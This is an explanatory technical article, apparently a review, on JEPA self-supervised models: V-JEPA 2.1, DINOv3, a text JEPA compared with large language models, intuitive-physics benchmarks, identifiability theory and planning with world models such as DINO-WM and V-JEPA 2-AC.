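Earlier V-JEPA models learned only from errors on hidden pieces, so the representation of a visible piece did not have to describe that exact spot. V-JEPA 2.1 applies the loss to visible pieces too, and at several depths of the network instead of only at the end. As TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) explains, this ties each piece to its place and time. Recognition was not the main purpose of the new version, but the change should help with tasks such as estimating depth, where the model has to give an answer for every point in a picture.

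Other groups have matched much of V-JEPA 2's performance with far less data. *Rethinking JEPA* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Apple's SALT, which trains a teacher network to predict pixels, freezes it, and then trains a student to predict the teacher's representations, so the target no longer moves during the student's training.

*Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores for networks of about 300 million weights. SALT scored 74.9% on Something-Something v2 after training on 3.6 million videos, and V-JEPA 2 scored 73.7% after training on 22 million. SALT did worse on Diving-48, a test of recognizing dives (82.5% against 89.0%). Pixel prediction can evidently be a useful first stage for a model that later predicts representations, which is somewhat at odds with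 LeCun's advice to abandon it.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also built their own JEPA, JEP-AV, which processes pictures and sound in one network. It predicts how closely a hidden piece of the input matches each of a set of learned prototypes, rather than the piece's exact representation. Trained on silent video, using the same two million clips as the original V-JEPA, it reached 73.5% on Something-Something v2, compared with 71.8% for V-JEPA 2.1's recipe with the same data and network size. A better loss can apparently replace a good deal of video. That is useful for a company like AMI Labs, whose customers will not have a million hours of recordings of their machines.

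### DINO: a relative of JEPA

Meta's DINO models are the most common comparison for JEPAs, and several JEPA researchers use them as ready-made encoders. They closely resemble I-JEPA, which also uses a slowly updated copy of its encoder to supply the training targets.

DINO makes several altered copies, or views, of a picture, with different crops and colours, and trains the network to give matching outputs for all of them. It has no predictor, so by LeCun's definitions it is a joint-embedding architecture but not a predictive one. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) distinguishes methods like DINO, which compare views symmetrically, from JEPAs, which predict in one direction.

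In practice, JEPAs overlap with methods like DINO. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also use iBOT's loss, which hides patches and trains the network to match their representations, much as I-JEPA does. In a 2024 paper, Bardes and colleagues listed iBOT and DINOv2 among the successful JEPAs. JEP-AV, which its creators call a JEPA, borrows the idea of matching prototypes from methods like DINO.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) presented the current version. It learned from 1.689 billion pictures posted publicly on Instagram (*UltraBench 2*, 2026). Its largest network has 6.7 billion weights, about six times as many as DINOv2's, according to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025).

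DINOv3's main technical advance addresses the problem that V-JEPA 2.1 also tackled. During long training, DINO's description of the whole picture keeps improving while its descriptions of individual patches get worse. The remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network to measure how similar each patch is to every other patch, then keeps those similarities roughly constant while the representations continue to change. Siméoni reports that DINOv3 beat specialized systems on a broad range of visual tasks without further training of the encoder. The JEPA line therefore has no clear lead over its closest relative on still pictures, and its advantage is in video.

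### Medicine and biology

Hospitals have many recordings but few labels, which makes self-supervised learning attractive. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Representation Learning Framework for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) uses I-JEPA as a building block for a model of electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. LeCellModel, mentioned earlier, applies the approach to gene activity. Medical imaging also relies on the DINO family. *HERO* (2026) is an encoder for microscope images of cancer tissue that uses DINO's loss, iBOT's loss and Gram anchoring. Training it took about ten days on 32 A100 processors, or close to 7,700 processor-hours, more than six times what I-JEPA needed in 2023.

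### Bringing JEPA to language

LeCun accepts that generative prediction works well for text, so language is the hardest area in which to show that a JEPA is useful. VL-JEPA, which LeCun, Pascale Fung and colleagues introduced in December 2025, generates text only when someone needs it. An encoder turns a video into representations, and a predictor uses these and a question to predict the representation of the answer.

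If the right answer is "the glass broke", a model that predicts tokens also has to learn when to choose "broke", "shattered" or "smashed". In a good representation space these answers lie close together, so VL-JEPA can learn the meaning without predicting the exact wording. A small decoder turns the representation into words when they are needed. A system watching a kitchen could update its representation continuously and produce a sentence only when something changed.

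Villar-Corrales and colleagues note that some JEPAs replace the usual prediction error with a contrastive loss. VL-JEPA is one of them, although LeCun objected to contrastive training in 2022.

LLM-JEPA, by Hai Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, leaves the language model in place. It suits material that exists in two forms, such as a request in plain English and the database query that carries it out. Training combines two terms:

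next-token loss + *λ* × *D*(*P*(*E*(request)), *E*(query))

The first term preserves the model's ability to generate text. The second trains it to predict the query's representation from the request's, and *λ* sets the weight of this second term. LLM-JEPA therefore adds to next-token prediction, so its success would not be evidence that next-token prediction is a dead end.

### The small text model that "beat" 72 billion weights

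*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026), the October paper that Cadot reported on, makes a stronger case against next-token prediction. It starts from an idea that Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. As vision and language models grow, their representations become more alike. The hypothesis, named after Plato's cave, is that they are converging on a shared picture of reality.

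The standard test uses 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten other pictures whose representations are closest. A text model does the same with the captions. The score is the share of neighbours that appear in both lists, and two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

Balestriero and LeCun trained a text encoder with 109 million weights and compared its neighbours with those of DINOv2.

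| Text model | Weights | Agreement with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA, two descriptions of one picture | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 0.151 |
| CLIP's text encoder | not listed | 0.124 |
| Same network and texts, next-token prediction | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Same network and texts, two masked copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |

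On this measure, the small model did better than language models up to 660 times its size. It shared 1.8 of ten neighbours with DINOv2, while Qwen2.5-72B shared 1.5. The small model was also ahead when Balestriero and LeCun used other vision models, a second set of pictures and a different measure of similarity.

#### Why the pairs matter

The text JEPA learned from pairs of texts that describe the same picture. "A dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea" share almost no words, so the encoder has to represent the scene to give them similar representations. Two masked copies of one sentence share wording as well as meaning, so the encoder may represent the wording instead.

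Balestriero and LeCun turn this into a theorem. Their loss has the form

average of *ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*′)) + Ω(*f*)

where *x* and *x*′ are the two members of a pair, *ℓ* measures how far apart their representations are, and Ω prevents collapse. Neither term changes if one rotates all the representations together. Now suppose that one encoder learns from pictures and another from captions, and that their pairs connect the same scenes. The two encoders are then solving the same problem with differently written inputs. If that problem has only one solution apart from rotations, they must end up with the same representation, up to a rotation.

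The proof assumes that every picture and every caption fully determines its scene, but real captions don't. Balestriero and LeCun say that none of their experiments meets all the theorem's conditions. The theorem also leaves out learned predictors and actions, so it doesn't cover the world models that AMI Labs wants to build. The text model has no predictor and compares the two representations directly, so it isn't a JEPA in the strict sense if DINO is excluded for that reason.

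They also argue that next-token prediction is a JEPA with badly chosen pairs. If *h* is the representation of the text so far and *w*ᵥ the vector for token *v*, the usual loss for the correct next token *y* is

−*h* · *w*ᵧ + log(the sum over all tokens *v* of exp(*h* · *w*ᵥ))

The first term rewards a match between the text and its continuation, and the second prevents every text from matching every continuation. The pair here is the beginning of a document and its next token, which share an author and a style as well as a subject. This explanation is neat, but it shows a similarity of form and does not by itself prove that language models must represent the world poorly.

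#### How strong is the comparison?

The choice of pairs clearly matters, even allowing for Balestriero and LeCun having tuned their settings only for the winning method. The best evidence is in the table's rows for models with 109 million weights, which use the same network and texts and differ only in their training task. Their agreement ranges from 0.088 to 0.184.

The comparison with large language models is much less even, because the text JEPA was trained on descriptions of 940 million web pictures and the test also uses descriptions of pictures. Each training picture had three texts, two of them generated from the picture by an AI captioner. The text model therefore learned indirectly from a system that had processed the pictures, though it never processed them itself. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioner's texts with paraphrases made from the original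 text alone, and agreement fell from 0.107 to 0.060. They acknowledge that the wins over large language models depend on the captioner.

The headline figure of 0.184 is an average of three training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, reached 0.121. The average of all four is 0.168, still above every language model tested.

A second widely repeated claim is that a JEPA trained on good pairs needs 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction. The JEPA reached 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, and the next-token model scored 0.111 after 900 million. But Balestriero and LeCun did not test the next-token model earlier in that run. It might have reached the same level sooner, so 42 is closer to an upper estimate than a measurement.

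#### What the result doesn't show

The better picture of the world that Cadot described is closer agreement with DINOv2, a vision model, about which scenes are similar. DINOv2 is a reasonable reference, but a model can match it and still be wrong. By Balestriero and LeCun's own definitions, DINOv2 also learned from badly chosen pairs.

The agreement does have practical uses. Balestriero and LeCun used an existing method to line up the text model with DINOv2 without any matched pictures and captions, then sorted photographs into 100 categories by comparing them with the category names. The right category was among the first five guesses 64% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen3-8B, a language model about 70 times larger.

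None of the main experiments tests reasoning, mathematics, programming or conversation. The large models in the comparison were released in 2024, well before the strongest systems of 2026. The 109-million-weight model is an encoder, so it can't write text. For their best picture captions, Balestriero and LeCun connected the vision encoders to a text JEPA's representation space with a single linear map, and used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model trained to predict the next token, to write the sentences.

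## Does a JEPA learn how the physical world works?

According to the Singapore Economic Development Board, LeCun says AMI Labs already has prototypes with "some level of common sense". Recognition scores aren't enough to tell whether that is true, because a network can learn to label a clip "dropping a cup" without predicting that the cup will fall. Psychologists have the same difficulty with infants, who can't explain what they expect, and V-JEPA's developers adopted the method psychologists use.

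### A test made for infants

In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants watch two nearly identical scenes, one of which shows something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If infants look longer at the impossible scene, psychologists infer that they expected the ball to go on existing.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, gave V-JEPA the same kind of test, with prediction error in place of looking time:

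1. The program takes a window of 16 or 32 frames from a video.
2. The encoder *E* processes only the first *C* frames, and the predictor *P* predicts the representation of the rest.
3. The target encoder *E*′ processes the whole window, which gives the actual representation of the later frames.
4. The surprise at time *t* is the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

 *S*ₜ = ‖*P*(*E*(first frames)) − *E*′(later frames)‖₁

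5. The program moves the window forward by two frames, repeats the calculation, and averages the surprise over the video.
6. It does the same for the other video in the pair. The one with the higher average counts as the model's choice for "impossible", so guessing would score 50%.

V-JEPA needs no further training for this, because hiding the later frames just gives it another gap to fill.

"Surprise" here measures only how badly the network predicted. An ordinary object entering from the side also raises it, so the test compares matched videos. The differences between possible and impossible videos are also small. In IntPhys clips about objects that vanish or appear, average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, and it varied from one video to the next by more than that difference.

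### What V-JEPA expects

Garrido and colleagues tested models on three sets of videos. V-JEPA picked the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys and 66% from GRASP, which are both computer-generated, and in 62% of pairs from InfLevel-lab, which shows real objects. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did little better than untrained networks. The same was true of Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two multimodal language models that had to answer a written question about each pair.

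To measure accuracy on each principle, they trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on instructional videos. The table gives its average accuracy, with the average for untrained networks in brackets.

| Principle | What goes wrong in the impossible video | IntPhys (%) | GRASP (%) | InfLevel-lab (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | An object vanishes or appears from nowhere | 86 (51) | 71 (54) | 72 (53) |
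| Continuity | An object jumps between places | 86 (51) | 65 (55) | – |
| Shape constancy | An object changes shape | 84 (52) | – | – |
| Support | An object stays up without support | – | 98 (58) | – |
| Gravity | A dropped object doesn't fall | – | 75 (55) | no clear gain |
| Inertia | An object changes direction by itself | – | 62 (54) | – |
| Solidity | An object passes through another | – | no clear gain | no clear gain |
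| Collision | An object stays still when another hits it | – | no clear gain | – |
| Colour constancy | An object changes colour | – | no clear gain | – |

The two failures on InfLevel-lab are partly due to the test's design, which introduces the objects in a separate video that V-JEPA can't remember. The failures on solidity and collision in GRASP are more serious, because a robot clearing a table has to predict what happens when a plate touches a glass. Garrido and colleagues suspect that V-JEPA processes too few frames per second and that its training videos contain too few interactions between objects. They also suggest that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), an opinion paper, also argues that video may not be enough.

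Unexpectedly, V-JEPA did best when trained on instructional videos and was almost at chance when trained only on the movement clips of Something-Something v2. Recognizing a movement and predicting how objects should behave are therefore fairly separate skills.

V-JEPA's accuracy stayed above 70% for every principle in IntPhys when it was trained on only 128 hours of unique video. Garrido and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that knowledge of these principles has to be built in, as some psychologists believe it is in infants. The result does show that a network can learn some of these expectations from video. But unlike an infant, V-JEPA went through the same 128 hours about 2,000 times.

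They also chose the number of visible frames that gave the best score for each principle, so the results are somewhat optimistic. V-JEPA still did clearly better than chance with the same setting for every principle. On IntPhys's private test set, it matched or beat human volunteers on every principle.

### IntPhys 2

Once a model can match people on a test, the test is no longer much use for measuring progress. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) replaces the earlier test with 1,416 more realistic videos, made with a video-game engine. Objects stay hidden for longer, sometimes because the camera turns away.

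The videos come in groups of four. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either continues straight or changes course. Rolling straight is possible without the brick and impossible with it, so a model can't succeed by always treating one kind of movement as impossible.

| Model | What it predicts | IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
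|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Learned representations | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Learned representations | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | An autoencoder's codes | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | Pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | – | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA 2's score of 57.5% means it got 291 of 506 pairs right. That is better than chance would usually give, but Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings for most models and report the best. They ran the held-out set only once, and V-JEPA 2 got 97 of its 172 pairs right. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in 20.

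Memory is probably part of the problem, since the videos last about ten seconds and V-JEPA models process only a few seconds at a time. Realism seems to matter less. V-JEPA 2 scored 54% on the easiest scenes, which have plain surroundings and colourful shapes, and 59% on the hardest.

The old IntPhys scores also weaken Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that V-JEPA succeeded because it predicts in a learned, abstract representation space. Cosmos, which predicts an autoencoder's codes, came within two points of V-JEPA 2, so predicting something more compact than pixels may be enough for this test.

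V-JEPA 2 may also encode more information about physics than its surprise scores measure. The French Tech Journal described a layer-by-layer study in which the network began to separate possible from impossible events about a third of the way through. The most useful representations were in the middle of the network, but the surprise test uses the final ones.

### Do JEPAs beat general models at physics?

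In July 2026, Pascale Fung used IntPhys 2 and four other benchmarks in a talk at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. She argued that LLMs learn about the world second-hand, from text, and therefore can't predict physical forces. Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺* reported the scores:

| Benchmark | What it tests | People (%) | Best general model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPhy | Physical reasoning and control in simulations | 64.7 | 41.2 |
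| IntPhys 2 | Spotting impossible events | nearly perfect | 55.6 |
| PhysBench | Questions about objects and how they move | 95.9 | under 52 |
| PAI-Bench | Questions about videos from robots and cars | 93.2 | about 65 |
| WorldPrediction | Choosing or ordering the steps of an activity | nearly perfect | 50 |

Some of the models were old by then. The 55.6% on IntPhys 2 is Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 2025, and the DeepPhy comparison included GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. These figures don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do, so it is unclear whether general models still score near chance on IntPhys 2.

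The case for JEPA is weak even against the older models. Of the five benchmarks, Fung cited a JEPA result only for IntPhys 2, where V-JEPA 2 led Gemini by only two points. V-JEPA 2 also had the easier task, since it compared two videos while Gemini judged them one at a time. On the other four, she compared general models with people, which doesn't show whether a JEPA would do better. A JEPA on its own couldn't attempt all of them, because the questions in *PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) require answers in words, and the benchmark also tests the quality of generated video.

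The comparison that still holds is the one between V-JEPA 2 and people, who are almost 40 points ahead.

### When does a JEPA recover the true state of the world?

Tests like these measure what a particular network has learned. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) asked in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* whether one can prove that a JEPA will learn the right thing.

Suppose the true state of a scene is a list of *N* numbers, *z*, such as positions and brightness. A camera turns *z* into an image in some complicated way, and the encoder turns the image into a representation, *h*(*z*). The state is **linearly identifiable** if the best possible encoder has to satisfy

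*h*(*z*) = *Qz*

where *Q* is a rotation or reflection. The representation is then the true state seen from a different angle. Distances are unchanged, and a linear probe can read off every variable.

Klindt and colleagues prove this under the following conditions:

- The true variables are independent of each other, and so are their changes.
- Their overall distribution stays the same over time.
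- Each new value depends on the old value plus independent random noise.
- Each variable has a Gaussian distribution, and its expected next value is proportional to its current one.
- The representation has exactly *N* numbers.

Together, the first four give

*z*′ = *ρz* + √(1 − *ρ*²) *η*

where *z*′ is the next state, *η* is Gaussian noise and *ρ*, between 0 and 1, measures how similar successive states are. LeJEPA brings *h*(*z*) and *h*(*z*′) close together while SIGReg keeps the representations Gaussian. The theorem says that the average squared distance between them can't be less than

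2(1 − *ρ*)*N*

and that an encoder reaches this minimum only if *h*(*z*) = *Qz*.

This is because any nonlinear transformation of the true variables makes them harder to predict. With *ρ* = 0.9, a linear feature has a correlation of 0.9 between successive states, but a purely quadratic feature has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean, taking some standard results as given.

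### A world with two variables

One example is a scene with a ball at position *z*₁ under a lamp of brightness *z*₂. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and *ρ* = 0.9, so the minimum loss is 2 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.40.

| First output | Second output | Gaussian? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *z*₁ | *z*₂ | Yes | 0.40 |
| (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 | (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2 | Yes | 0.40 |
| *z*₁ | (*z*₂² − 1)/√2 | No | 0.58 |
| *z*₁ | *z*₂, with its sign reversed when *z*₁ is negative | Yes | 0.92 |

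The last encoder passes SIGReg perfectly, but the meaning of its second output depends on where the ball is. Its loss is high because that output flips whenever the ball crosses the middle, and this loss comes mainly from the term that pulls the encodings of successive states together.

The second encoder is as good as the first, although each of its outputs mixes position and brightness. Klindt and colleagues warn against representations that scramble an object's position with its colour, but their theorem allows such mixing if it is linear. Someone with labelled examples can easily undo it, but without labels, nothing in the representation indicates which direction corresponds to position.

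### Why the distribution has to be Gaussian

Suppose the ball is instead equally likely to be anywhere between two walls, at −1 and +1. A linear copy of its position would also be evenly spread, so SIGReg would penalize it for not being Gaussian. To avoid the penalty, the encoder has to stretch some distances and shrink others.

Dropping SIGReg and requiring only uncorrelated outputs with equal variance, roughly as VICReg does, doesn't solve the problem. If the ball drifts at random between the walls, its most predictable feature is proportional to sin(*πz*/2). Moving the ball from 0 to 0.5 changes this feature by 0.71 units, but moving it from 0.5 to 1 changes it by only 0.29. The feature therefore preserves the order of positions but distorts the distances between them. Klindt and colleagues prove that, among worlds that meet the first three conditions, only those with Gaussian variables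 avoid this distortion.

In *LeJEPA*, the Gaussian was a target for the representation, whereas here it is an assumption about the world. The theorem gives no reason to prefer SIGReg over VICReg. Both recovered the true state almost perfectly in artificial worlds with up to 2,048 variables.

Real training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also put a limit on the error. If the loss is *δ* above its minimum and the outputs' covariances are off by *ε*, then the average squared error is at most

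*D* + (*ε* + *D*)², where *D* = *δ*/(2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*))

In the lamp example, an excess loss of 0.018 and perfect covariances give a limit of 0.11, which is small compared with the total variance of 2. But if successive states are much more alike, with *ρ* = 0.99, the same excess loss gives a limit of about 1.7, which guarantees very little. Neighbouring video frames are usually very similar, so the loss has to be extremely close to its minimum for the guarantee to be useful.

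### The Reacher experiment

Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, so its true state is two angles. They trained one encoder on images of the arm at randomly chosen angles that met the Gaussian conditions, and another on 10,000 recordings of the arm carrying out its task.

With the random angles and *ρ* = 0.99, the true state and the representation predicted each other with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear match. With the recordings, the angles never explained more than half of the variation in the representation. Recovery of the angles also depended heavily on the gap between the paired frames. A linear probe recovered the two angles with *R*² values of 0.80 and 0.78 when the frames were eight steps apart. When the frames were consecutive, it recovered the first angle fairly well and the second not at all.

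The planning test used 30 pairs of start and goal images. For each pair, Klindt and colleagues drew a straight line between the two images' representations, found the real image closest to each point on the line, and measured how far the joints would have to move. The encoder trained on random angles gave paths about as short as those planned with the true angles, while the other encoder's paths were longer. This supports their fourth theorem, that planning in the representation gives the same plan as planning in the true state. But the experiment involved no motor commands and no learned model of their effects.

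The planning theorem also assumes that rotating the state doesn't change the cost. The distance to a goal meets this condition if the same encoder processes the goal image, but a cost for straining a particular joint meets it only if someone has worked out which direction in the representation corresponds to that joint. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), which builds on the theorem, calls this assumption strong.

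### What follows for real scenes

Few real scenes meet the conditions. A cup moves with the hand that holds it, so their positions aren't independent. A door is usually either open or shut, so its position doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution. Klindt and colleagues reply that many useful variables combine many small influences, which tends to make them Gaussian, but they describe this as an argument rather than evidence.

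They recommend collecting data through nearly random exploration. This is feasible for a simulated arm but much less so for the industrial machines that AMI Labs hopes to model. A jet engine, for example, runs mostly at a few normal settings, and airlines will not run one at random settings to collect data.

Designers also have to guess how many variables matter. When Klindt and colleagues gave the encoder fewer outputs than the world had variables, it recovered some variables well and the rest poorly. On photographs, where nobody knows the true state, they could only test whether a linear probe could read off labelled features. LeJEPA averaged 67.7%, compared with 65.6% for DINOv2, which was trained on far more images. This result is encouraging but doesn't show that LeJEPA recovered the true variables.

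The theorem also leaves out actions. In a test with eight variables, adding a predictor made almost no difference (*R*² stayed at about 0.99), but that predictor didn't receive actions either. Cui and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Littwin and colleagues that extends identifiability to JEPA world models with a Gaussian penalty. For worlds that aren't Gaussian, Klindt and colleagues suggest preventing collapse by training the model to infer which action led from one state to the next, though they haven't proved that this works.

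### The brittleness benchmark

Tech Times covered the theorem together with a second preprint, a benchmark study that found current world models brittle. This was evidently *stable-worldmodel*, by Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), including LeCun and Balestriero. It presents an open platform that runs different world models on the same simulated tasks and lets researchers change colours, shapes, masses or friction.

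Their main example is Push-T, in which the system pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. In situations like those in training, LeWorldModel succeeded in 94% of attempts, DINO-WM in 92% and PLDM, an earlier JEPA, in 78%. Maes and colleagues then changed one visible feature at a time, using a version of the test that was harder even before these changes.

| Change | LeWorldModel (% success) | PLDM (% success) | DINO-WM (% success) |
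|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Background colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Pusher's colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block's colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Pusher's size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block's size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Pusher's shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block's shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |

Changing the background's colour cut the two JEPAs' success rate from about 50% to 6%, even though the colour has no effect on how a block slides. Whatever they had learned about pushing depended on how the training scenes looked. New colours had less effect on DINO-WM, which uses a frozen encoder trained on a wide variety of pictures, though its success rate was lower to begin with. These are small models trained on a single task, so the results don't show that a much larger JEPA would be equally sensitive to such changes.

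Prediction error was a poor guide to which plans would fail. Maes and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts under four degrees of unfamiliarity, and their prediction errors largely overlapped. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reports the same problem in JEPA world models. Across the environments it compared, the largest improvement in prediction brought the smallest improvement in planning. The surprise tests also rely on prediction error, so a good score on IntPhys is weak evidence that a model can plan.

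Changes that do affect the physics are difficult for another reason. Most JEPA predictors receive only the last few states, which may not reveal how heavy or slippery something is. In *AdaJEPA* (2026), a model that had learned to steer a point through a maze failed when the point became lighter or met more resistance. It recovered when given a small training update each time it replanned. *LeMémoire* (2026) keeps the weights fixed and stores the results of the system's own actions, from which it infers properties such as friction or motor delay. Its 82 test conditions include values outside the training range and properties that never varied in training.

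## How does a JEPA world model choose actions?

A JEPA world model only predicts the results of actions, so the system also needs a planner to propose actions and compare their predicted results. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) calls planning "the practical reason we care about world models". Current JEPA planners use a simplified version of Mode 2, the planning loop in LeCun's 2022 paper. Most replace Mode 2's cost module with a picture of the desired result.

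### The planning loop

Suppose a robot arm has to move a cup to the other side of a table. Planning works as follows:

1. A person supplies a goal image, which shows the cup where it should end up. The encoder turns it into a representation *g*, and the current camera image into *s*₀.
2. The planner proposes many sequences of *n* actions, *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁. For each one, the predictor computes a rollout from *s*₀ to a predicted end state, *ŝ*ₙ.
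3. The planner scores each sequence by the distance between that end state and the goal:

 *C*(*a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁) = ‖*ŝ*ₙ − *g*‖²

4. It uses the scores to propose better sequences, and tests these in the same way for several rounds.
5. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new image and plans again.

Step 5 makes this model-predictive control. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the replanning helps. The system got a simulated point through a door in a wall in 74% of attempts when it carried out a whole plan without taking another image, and in 96% when it replanned. In a maze, replanning raised the success rate from 80% to 98%.

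The cost depends only on the last predicted state. A plan that swings the arm within a millimetre of a wine glass therefore has the same cost as one that stays well away from it, as long as both end in the same predicted state.

### Searching with the cross-entropy method

There are too many possible action sequences to try them all, so most JEPA planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples sequences at random and gradually concentrates on the promising ones.

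Take a world whose state is a single number and whose actions add to it, so *s*′ = *s* + *a*. The start is 0, the goal is 3, and the plan has two steps. In the first round, the planner draws four sequences:

| Sampled actions | Predicted end state | Cost (squared distance to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 0.6) | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| (1, 2.2) | 3.2 | 0.04 |

The planner keeps the best two samples, (2, 0.6) and (1, 2.2), and averages them. The mean, (1.5, 1.4), ends at 2.9 and has a cost of 0.01, lower than that of any sample.

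The planner then draws new samples around this mean, narrowing their spread to match that of the sequences it kept. If the first round used a standard deviation of 1 for both actions, the next round would use 0.5 for the first action and 0.8 for the second. After several rounds the samples lie close together, and their mean becomes the plan.

Real planners use many more samples. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) drew 300 sequences per round, kept the best 30, and ran 30 rounds on their block-pushing task, so the model evaluated 9,000 sequences for each plan. They note that CEM may settle on a plan that isn't the best one, and that it works less well as the number of action variables grows. Averaging the best sequences can also produce a bad plan, because if half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their mean may run straight into it.

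### Following the gradient instead

A JEPA is differentiable, so a planner can also calculate how a small change in each action would alter the cost, and adjust every action accordingly:

*a*ₜ ← *a*ₜ − *η* ∂*C*/∂*a*ₜ

where *η* sets the size of the adjustment. In the number example, *C* = (*a*₀ + *a*₁ − 3)², and its slope with respect to either action is 2(*a*₀ + *a*₁ − 3). At (0, 1) the slope is −4. With *η* = 0.1, both actions rise by 0.4, and the new plan (0.4, 1.4) ends at 1.8. The next update takes it to 2.28. With *η* = 0.25, the first update would have reached 3 exactly.

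Each gradient update needs one rollout and one backward calculation, whereas CEM needs hundreds of rollouts per round. LeCun had this method in mind when he made every module in his 2022 paper differentiable. The cost function in the number example is shaped like a smooth bowl, but those of learned models often aren't. Without replanning, Zhou and colleagues' system succeeded in 28% of attempts at pushing a block with gradients and 86% with CEM. In the maze, the figures were 22% and 80%.

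However, the type of gradient method matters a lot. On the same block-pushing task, Maes and colleagues got 26% with plain gradient descent and 84% with Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each variable. CEM reached 96%. With PLDM, Adam and CEM did about equally well (80% and 78%). Gradient planning is therefore more competitive than the first DINO-WM results suggest. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) replaces CEM with a gradient-based planner on a LeWorldModel-style model and adds a layer meant to keep plans safe despite prediction errors. *LeWAM* (2026), another JEPA, plans with batched gradients and includes a study on a physical robot.

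### DINO-WM: a ready-made encoder

DINO-WM avoids collapse by using a frozen DINOv2 encoder and training only a predictor, which has about 19 million weights. The encoder represents each image as 196 patches with 384 numbers each. The predictor receives up to three past frames and the actions, and learns to predict the patches of a later frame.

The training data are recordings of actions and their results, with no rewards and no information about the task. For the maze, the actions were completely random. Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with three earlier world models, trained on the same recordings:

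| Task (simulated) | DINO-WM (% success) | DreamerV3 (% success) | IRIS (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer a ball through a maze | 98 | 100 | 74 |
| Get through a door in a wall | 96 | 100 | 4 |
| Move a two-joint arm into a given pose | 92 | 64 | 18 |
| Push a T-shaped block into place (Push-T) | 90 | 30 | 32 |

The third rival, TD-MPC2, failed every time. It normally learns its representation from rewards, which these recordings lacked, so the comparison is better evidence of how the methods learn without rewards than of how they perform in general. DINO-WM's clearest advantage was in tasks involving contact or precise poses.

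When Zhou and colleagues replaced the separate patches with DINOv2's single summary of the whole image, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. A summary can record that the picture contains a block without recording precisely where its corners are.

The amount of training data mattered just as much. DINO-WM solved 8% of the Push-T problems when trained on 200 recordings, 48% with 1,000, and 92% with 18,500. Its success rate was 82% when walls and doors were in new positions, but only 34% with block shapes absent from training. The same model can be used for new goals without retraining, but it may still fail with new objects.

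DINO-WM was also slow. Making one plan with 100 samples and ten rounds took 53 seconds on a professional graphics processor.

### V-JEPA 2-AC: robot arms in new laboratories

V-JEPA 2-AC (short for "action-conditioned") applied the approach to real robots in 2025. Assran and colleagues froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a new predictor with about 300 million weights on top of it. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public dataset of people operating a Franka robot arm.

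The recordings could show failed attempts and did not need task descriptions. They included the position and orientation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper, seven numbers in all. The change in these numbers from one frame to the next served as the action. Training penalized errors in the next predicted frame. To prepare the predictor for rollouts, training also penalized errors after two steps, when the predictor had to continue from its own first prediction.

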